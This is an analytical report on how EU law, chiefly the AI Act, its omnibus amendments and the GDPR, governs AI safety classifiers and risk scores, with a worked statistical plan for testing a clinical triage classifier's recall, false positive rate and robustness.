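A provider that downloads an open guardrail model may fall within the exemption, which does not cover general-purpose AI models. A classifier that only labels text is probably not general-purpose, though it is usually a retrained version of a model that is. If the exemption applies, the provider would have no agreement and would have to produce all the evidence itself. But it could test the model as much as it liked, and the model would never change without its knowledge. This seems the better option for a small company.

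Employers can also take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper (2026) argues that a user who puts a general tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to a high-risk use defines its intended purpose, and may become the provider under Article 25. Under the omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that ignores such an exclusion would have to meet all the provider's duties without those documents.

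### The employer's duties and monitoring after sale

An employer that buys the assistant is a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must also monitor the system, and inform the provider and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

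Employers have evidence that the provider lacks. When a hospital recruits psychiatric nurses, applicants often mention self-harm and restraint, so the false positive rate might be 5% per message instead of 0.5%. Over 12 messages, 46% of harmless applicants would be flagged at least once, again assuming independent errors. A supermarket using the same software might see almost no false flags. The hospital could notice the problem by counting flags for each vacancy, but only if the provider shows it the flags. Article 26 does not require deployers to label a sample of conversations, which is the only way to find out how many of the flags are wrong.

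Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. For the classifier, the plan could include nightly test messages and a random sample of unflagged interviews for people to read, though the article requires neither. The omnibus dropped the compulsory template for the plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for recruitment systems.

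### Standards that might supply the numbers

The EU usually fills gaps like these with harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that standard covers. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for standards covering Articles 9 to 15, which include nearly all the technical duties above.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard had been published by then and the rest were still in development. CEN-CENELEC wrote EN 18286, and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality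 management, but not with Article 15's accuracy requirements. A provider therefore has an approved way to show that it has a procedure for testing its classifier, but not yet one to show that the classifier is accurate.

The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to be more open about how the standards are made. It matters who takes part in writing them because they could settle what "appropriate" accuracy means.

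The omnibus mentions classifiers in one place. Its new ban covers AI systems that can foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and that lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law, list prompt guardrails and content classification among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Lawmakers set no recall figure, even though hardly anyone disputes the harm.

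### When the score is about a person

A session score may describe the person who wrote the messages, whereas a moderation score describes a message. When a score describes a person, its purpose can bring it within the EU AI Act.

An assistant that gave recruiters a "hostility" score for each applicant, built up over the interview, would be evaluating candidates, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. The European Commission's recruitment examples include background checks that produce composite risk scores or labels such as "low" and "high risk". A system that scored employees' conversations with an internal chatbot to find troublemakers could also be high-risk, because Annex III covers monitoring workers' behaviour.

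A consumer chatbot that keeps a running self-harm score on a user is very likely profiling that user, but profiling doesn't add a system to Annex III. It only prevents systems already listed there from using the exception to high-risk status. The safety notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next therefore don't seem to make it high-risk. If a clinic used a similar score to decide which emergency patients to treat first, its system would fall under Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage.

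Scores that predict violence come close to the ban in Article 5 on assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A flag for a written threat against a named sheriff's office is based on something the person did, so it would be much easier to defend than a score that rose because a user was young, lonely and angry. It is uncertain how far the ban applies to companies that assess users for their own purposes and not for the police.

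The Act's rules on inferring emotions depend on the type of data used more than on which method makes more mistakes. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, and the European Union's new list of system types also puts it under biometrics. The ban on inferring emotions at work does not repeat the word "biometric", but in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices the Commission interprets the ban as limited to biometric data and extends it to job applicants. The assistant may therefore infer from an applicant's words that she is angry, subject to the high-risk duties. If it infers this from her voice in a phone interview, the provider and the employer risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

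Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but organisations that use it must inform the people it analyses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service line that analyses callers' mood to route their calls. A crisis line that did this would have to tell its callers, and some might then hang up.

### Sending applicants' words to another company

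The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies alongside the AI Act. What applicants write is personal data, and any mention of illness, religion or union membership falls into a special category that companies may process only on narrow grounds. Applicants disclose such details even when the assistant doesn't ask for them.

The moderation vendor normally acts as a processor, handling the data under a contract and only on the provider's or employer's instructions. If it also uses the messages to improve its own model, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal ground. Sending messages to servers outside the EU requires an additional legal ground.

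The GDPR also limits personal data to what is necessary, which is in tension with conversational scoring because it works by sending more text. A test can help settle how much is necessary. Suppose the API catches 80% of harmful interviews from the latest message alone, 88% from the last five messages and 89% from the whole transcript. The five-message window is then easy to justify, but it is hard to justify repeatedly sending everything an applicant has written for one more percentage point of recall.

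Logs raise the same conflict. Article 26 requires six months of logs, but the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. An employer could keep the scores and delete the messages, but then it could not rescan the text after a failure, which Anthropic was able to do. Keeping a small random sample of the messages under strict access controls would be a reasonable compromise.

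The omnibus's limits on special-category data make it harder to test the API for bias. Providers may use this data to detect bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, but they may not transmit it to "other parties" or give those parties access to it. It isn't clear whether a vendor acting as the provider's processor counts as another party, so a provider could not safely check whether the API flags disabled applicants more often by sending it real messages labelled by disability. Invented messages that are identical except for a mention of disability avoid this problem and better isolate the effect of that mention.

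The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An assistant that ended interviews at a score threshold would be an obvious candidate for this restriction. According to Arthur Cox, the Council of the EU has agreed its position on proposals to simplify the rules, so they may still change.

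### Flexible duties or fixed metrics

There is a good case for leaving numerical limits out of the law. Under a maximum false positive rate of 5%, the same model could pass or fail depending on who chose the harmless test prompts. A suitable limit also depends on what happens when a prompt is flagged. Legislators would have had to settle these details in 2024, for models that have since been replaced several times. Flexible duties can still have force, because a regulator can ask why a provider chose a threshold, and a provider that never tested one will be unable to justify its choice.

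Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the duties on high-risk systems are already too demanding and that the omnibus delayed them without fixing this. A small provider might well agree, since it has to document evidence for seven articles without knowing how much is enough. With a clear number, it would at least know when to stop.

The opposite objection is that a provider can comply without showing that its classifier works. The provider chooses the metric, the test messages and the threshold. Providers of recruitment systems also assess their own systems, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can currently need assessment by an outside body. A bank could use a moderation service that misses every fraudulent request, but if it had a well-run quality management system, logged every call and trained its reviewers, its compliance file would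 look much like that of a bank whose classifier caught most of them.

That objection is the stronger one, but answering it requires figures that outsiders can compare, not a legal minimum. Providers would need to report recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use, measured on the system's own kind of traffic, with the number of cases behind each. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their metrics, and the omnibus confirms that the Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The Commission could use those guidelines to specify the form of the declaration without amending the Act.

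## What a test would have to show: a worked plan for a clinical triage assistant

The AI Act leaves the provider to choose the metric, the threshold and the test. As an example of what those choices involve, suppose a regional health service runs a chat assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to self-care, a family doctor or an emergency department. It handles 200,000 sessions a month, and the patient is in danger in 1 session out of 2,000. The service defines danger in advance as a case where an experienced nurse who read the session would want to reach the patient within the hour. A classifier scores every session, and the nurses have time to read 500 flagged sessions a month.

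### Targets set by the nurses' time

The service wants to catch at least 95% of the patients in danger. The other target follows from the size of the queue:

- Patients in danger: 200,000 / 2,000 = 100 a month, of whom the classifier flags 95.
- Room left for false alarms: 500 − 95 = 405.
- Harmless sessions: 199,900.
- Highest affordable false positive rate: 405 / 199,900, or about 0.2% per session.

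Precision would be 19%, so nurses would open about five sessions for each patient in danger. At five minutes a session, that is 42 hours of reading a month.

The false positive target barely depends on the recall target. Catching 99 patients instead of 95 would leave room for 401 false alarms, which is still 0.2%. The service should therefore aim for the highest recall it can get within the limit. It should also leave some slack for monthly variation in the number of flags. An average of 500 flags would overfill the queue in about half of all months. If flags arrive independently, an average of about 457 would keep the queue within 500 in nearly all months, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.18%.

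These targets are strict by the standards of published systems. At DeepContext's false positive rate of 3.5%, the nurses would get about 7,000 false alarms a month, and at the 1% that Anthropic reports for self-assessment, they would get about 2,000.

Two classifiers run in sequence might come closer to the targets. Suppose a fast one catches 98% of patients in danger and wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions. A slower, more capable model then rereads the flagged sessions, keeps 97% of the dangerous ones and clears nine-tenths of the harmless ones. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the combined recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 0.2%, but models trained on similar text tend to misjudge the same sessions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends testing safeguards singly and in combination, since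 parts that work alone can fail together. In this plan, only the combined figures count towards the targets.

### How many sessions to test

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a test with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes about 60 dangerous sessions without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of AI models and finds that 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%.

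Those are the smallest tests that could work, and many good classifiers would fail them. The table shows how often a classifier would pass two versions of the recall test. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would pass each version less than one time in twenty.

| Test | True miss rate 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dangerous sessions, no misses allowed | 4.6% | 30% | 55% |
| 155 dangerous sessions, up to three misses allowed | 4.6% | 62% | 93% |

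The service should use the larger test, because a classifier that misses only 1 patient in 100 would fail the smaller one almost half the time. A single miss is also weaker evidence of a poor classifier than it seems. Kaur compares how likely a result is under two hypotheses, such as miss rates of 5% and 2.5%. Sixty sessions without a miss are about 4.8 times as likely at the 2.5% rate. Sixty sessions with one miss are still 2.3 times as likely at that rate, yet the smaller test would reject the classifier.

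The false positive test should be bigger too. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would process 1,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm only 22% of the time. With 20,000 sessions and up to 29 false alarms allowed, it would pass 98% of the time. Even then, nurses would have to read only the flagged sessions, probably a few dozen, because an unflagged session can't be a false alarm.

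Dangerous sessions are much harder to collect. Finding 155 by reading sessions at random would mean reading about 310,000, which would take nearly 26,000 hours. The service would have to search sources such as incident reports, complaints, and the records of people who reached an emergency department soon after using the assistant. These sources include patients whom everyone overlooked at the time, and a test needs those cases most. Clinicians can write more sessions, but the results for real and invented patients should be kept separate.

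### Ten paraphrases are not ten patients

All of these numbers assume that the sessions are independent, meaning that the verdict on one doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Suppose the service has six written scenarios and asks a language model for ten versions of each. The resulting 60 dangerous sessions are not independent, because a classifier that recognises the scenario of a confused patient who took her heart tablets twice will probably recognise all ten versions, and one that misses it will probably miss most of them.

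Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sessions, m is the number written from each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on two versions of the same scenario, from 0 for unrelated verdicts to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 60 sessions count as about 11 independent ones, and a test with no misses supports a miss rate of at most 24%, compared with 5% if all 60 were independent. With ρ at 1, they count as six, and the limit rises to 39%. Writing 100 versions of each scenario instead of ten would raise the effective size only from 11 to 12. Reaching 60 would take 33 scenarios with ten versions each, or 60 sessions with nothing in common.

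Clustering by author or by patient is easier to miss. If one nurse writes all the scenarios, they will share her phrasing and her idea of what danger looks like. Among the harmless sessions, a patient with a chronic illness may return 20 times in a month and trigger the same false alarm each time. The service should therefore report how many patients, scenarios and authors each figure is based on.

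If the service adjusts the threshold after each disappointing result on the same test set, the threshold gradually comes to fit those sessions. The service should choose the threshold on one set of sessions, keep it fixed, and then run the test once on another set that nobody has used.

### Whose sessions, and who labels them

Kaur lists three conditions for generalising from a test to real use: enough cases, cases that resemble real use, and robustness that extends beyond the examples tested. A larger sample satisfies only the first.

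The harmless sessions should be a random sample of the assistant's own traffic, since a threshold set on another population can fail badly, as CRA-Net's did. This sample gives the false positive rate. The service also needs a second harmless set, matched to the dangerous sessions in length and subject, to test whether the classifier responds to danger or only to those features. Counting turns, which separated the CoSafe attacks perfectly, should give an AUROC near 0.5 on the matched set.

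Clinicians should label the sessions, and their agreement limits what the test can show. Two clinicians should label each session separately, without seeing the classifier's score, and a third should settle disagreements. The service should measure agreement on a set in which about half the sessions are dangerous. Dangerous sessions are rare in a random sample, so two clinicians could agree on almost all of it while disagreeing about the dangerous ones.

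If 3% of the 155 sessions labeled "dangerous" are mislabeled, about five of them are really harmless. A perfect classifier would leave all five unflagged, which would count as five misses and fail a test that allows three. Dropping every disputed session would solve this, but it would also remove the ambiguous patients whom a classifier is most likely to miss. The service should report recall both with and without the disputed sessions.

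Some sessions will also involve dangers that nobody thought to include in the classifier's training data. If the service trains its own classifier, it can leave one kind of danger out of training at a time, such as overdoses or allergic reactions, and then test on it, as the tests of CRA-Net did. If a vendor trained the classifier, the service can't know what the training data contained, but clinicians can write test sessions about dangers that don't appear in the vendor's documentation.

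A high average can hide a group of patients whom the classifier often misses. If it catches 60% of the patients in danger from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 98.9% of the others, overall recall is still 95%. The service therefore needs separate results for each language and for groups such as children, older people and patients with a disability. Real cases would arrive too slowly to provide these results. If 2% of sessions are in Turkish, about two Turkish-speaking patients a month are in danger, and collecting even 60 cases would take two and a half years, so Turkish-speaking clinicians would have to write most of the test. Testing eight groups with 155 dangerous sessions each takes 1,240 sessions, and a classifier with a miss rate of 1% in every group would still fail at least one of the eight tests nearly half the time. For small groups, the service may have to publish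 a wide margin of error and have nurses read more of those patients' sessions until it has better evidence.

### A flag that arrives in time

A flag counts toward recall even if it comes after the patient has closed the chat. For each dangerous session, clinicians should mark the turn at which a nurse would have stepped in, and the test should measure how long after that turn the flag appears. If the system flags 95 of 100 dangerous sessions, but 20 of those flags arrive after the patient's last message and the service has no phone number for those patients, it can help at most 75 of the 100 patients.

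The nurses' hours matter as much as the classifier's speed. Nurses who work from nine to five on weekdays cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. If dangerous sessions are spread evenly over the week, about 72 of the 95 flagged patients would write outside those hours and wait for the next shift, although the service aims to reach them within one hour. The service would need a night rota or an arrangement with an emergency line, and its test should include flags raised at three in the morning.

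### Attackers, a shadow run and the months after launch

Some patients will try to get past the classifier, perhaps because they want information about a lethal dose or fear that a nurse will call their family. People outside the service and its vendor should test how easily patients could do this. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give such testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, so that the estimate is conservative.

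A failed attack is useful evidence that a safeguard is strong only if the attackers usually beat weak safeguards and fail against strong ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a team beats 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. One failed attack by that team cuts the odds that the safeguard is weak rather than strong by a factor of nine. Five failed attacks by a team that beats 90% of weak safeguards and 85% of strong ones would provide slightly less evidence. The service could estimate how much its testers' success depends on the strength of the safeguard by also having them attack a deliberately weakened copy, without telling them which copy is which.

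Before relying on the classifier, the service should run it in shadow mode for a month, scoring every live session without letting the scores affect the chat. If the false positive rate is 0.2%, a month of traffic is enough to estimate it to within about 0.02 percentage points, far more precisely than any test set could. Nurses still have to read the flags and contact patients in danger, because it would be indefensible to know about the danger and do nothing.

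A shadow run is much less useful for measuring recall, because five missed patients would be hard to find among roughly 199,500 unflagged sessions. Checking which patients later came to an emergency department would identify some of them, but others will have gone elsewhere or recovered at home.

After launch, the daily test messages and call counts suggested earlier should cover the website, the phone app and any staff version, so that the classifier can't be off for months unnoticed, as Anthropic's biology classifiers were.

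The service should repeat the test after each vendor update. It can run the old and new versions on the same sessions and have nurses review only the sessions whose verdict changed. If the new version flags 40 more of 20,000 harmless sessions, the false positive rate has risen by 0.2 percentage points, and the nurses' queue will nearly double. A vendor that stores the messages it receives could train on the test sessions, so clinicians should regularly replace some of those sessions.

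### What published guidance covers

Government bodies and the AI industry have published advice on evaluating safeguards, mostly for companies that build frontier models and worry about weapons and cyberattacks. Much of it also applies to a clinic, but the clinic has to supply its own numbers.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing the resulting justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The first step is the most useful for the health service because it turns a vague aim into one that can be tested. For example, "keep patients safe" becomes "flag 95%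 of patients in danger before their last message, and at most 0.2% of other sessions". The institute's summary contains no sample sizes or pass marks. It also deals with misuse by users, whereas most patients in danger are trying to be understood.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to measurement by naming precision and recall as properties to test. It also recommends test conditions that mirror real use and monitoring after launch, but it gives no sample sizes or numerical targets either. That matters for precision, which depends on the base rate. The 19% precision in this clinic would be 99.8% on a test set in which half the cases were dangerous. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also advises testing both the underlying model and the whole system, which in the clinic includes the nurses.

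In January 2025, the US standards agency NIST released for public comment a second draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Comments on the first draft point to two gaps. The digital rights group CDT (2024) warned that developers' risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to products that other companies build on their models, and wanted developers to learn how to communicate that uncertainty. IAPS, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, requested more detail on responding to misuse after deployment. Both gaps would affect a health service that buys its classifier, because it relies on the vendor's figures and has to deal with the failures.

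GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Two of its proposals apply directly to triage. Developers should publish false positive rates on harmless prompts, and they should report results separately for each major deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An assistant that receives typed messages on a website and transcribed speech by phone would count as two deployments, and passing the test on one would be weak evidence that it would pass on the other.

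### CENTRY: a changing score with its uncertainty

Every test so far treats the classifier's output as a single number. A score that changes during a session could also show how uncertain it is, and in *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a way to do this for AI systems. They treat risk as a hidden quantity that software must infer. After each exchange, the software updates a probability distribution over the possible levels of risk, which gives both a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

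CENTRY rates the AI system, not its users. It keeps separate distributions for the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. At each step it predicts the next exchange, measures how surprising the actual one was, infers which component might explain the surprise, chooses a correction, and updates its own model.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given such a confident, unsourced reply a probability of 4%, so the reply's surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.2, above the alert level of 2.5. CENTRY now models the hidden data risk as a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.25. The rating is the probability that this risk is above zero, which is 0.977. Because the rating exceeds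 0.90, the software turns off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that the rating will then fall to about 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers for illustration and have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system. Most of the predicted fall comes from the assumption that the correction lowers the hidden risk by 0.55. Without that term, the same formula gives a rating of about 0.78. The rating also discards some of the information that makes the approach attractive. A distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 also gives 0.977, so the rating can't distinguish a slight risk estimated precisely from a larger one estimated with more uncertainty.

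The health service could apply the underlying idea to patients by keeping the whole probability distribution for each patient's severity. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, and a nurse should step in above 0.6. A man describes a sprained ankle in detail, and the software estimates his severity at 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A woman writes only that she took "some extra tablets", and the software estimates 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Ranking by the estimate alone puts the man first. But if the distributions are normal, the chance that the true severity is above 0.6 is about 9% for the woman and almost zero for the man.

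Banerjee and Raju derive a limit on false alarms that depends heavily on the assumption of normal variation. If the estimate for a safe system varies normally around its usual level, and the alarm threshold is d standard deviations above that level, the false alarm rate at each update is at most ½ exp(−d²/2). Limiting that rate to 0.2% requires a threshold about 3.3 standard deviations above the usual level. A triage session with eight updates would need a limit of about 0.025% per update to guarantee 0.2% for the whole session, which raises the threshold to about 3.9 standard deviations. Few real scores stay close to a normal distribution that far out, so the service would still have to count false alarms on its own traffic.

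Their validation proposals resemble the clinic's plan and include measuring detection delay and false alarms, and deliberately degrading one component to see whether the right rating changes. A predicted probability also needs a calibration test. Checking a predicted 9% chance of danger to within three percentage points would take about 350 sessions with that prediction, each with a label that clinicians agree on.
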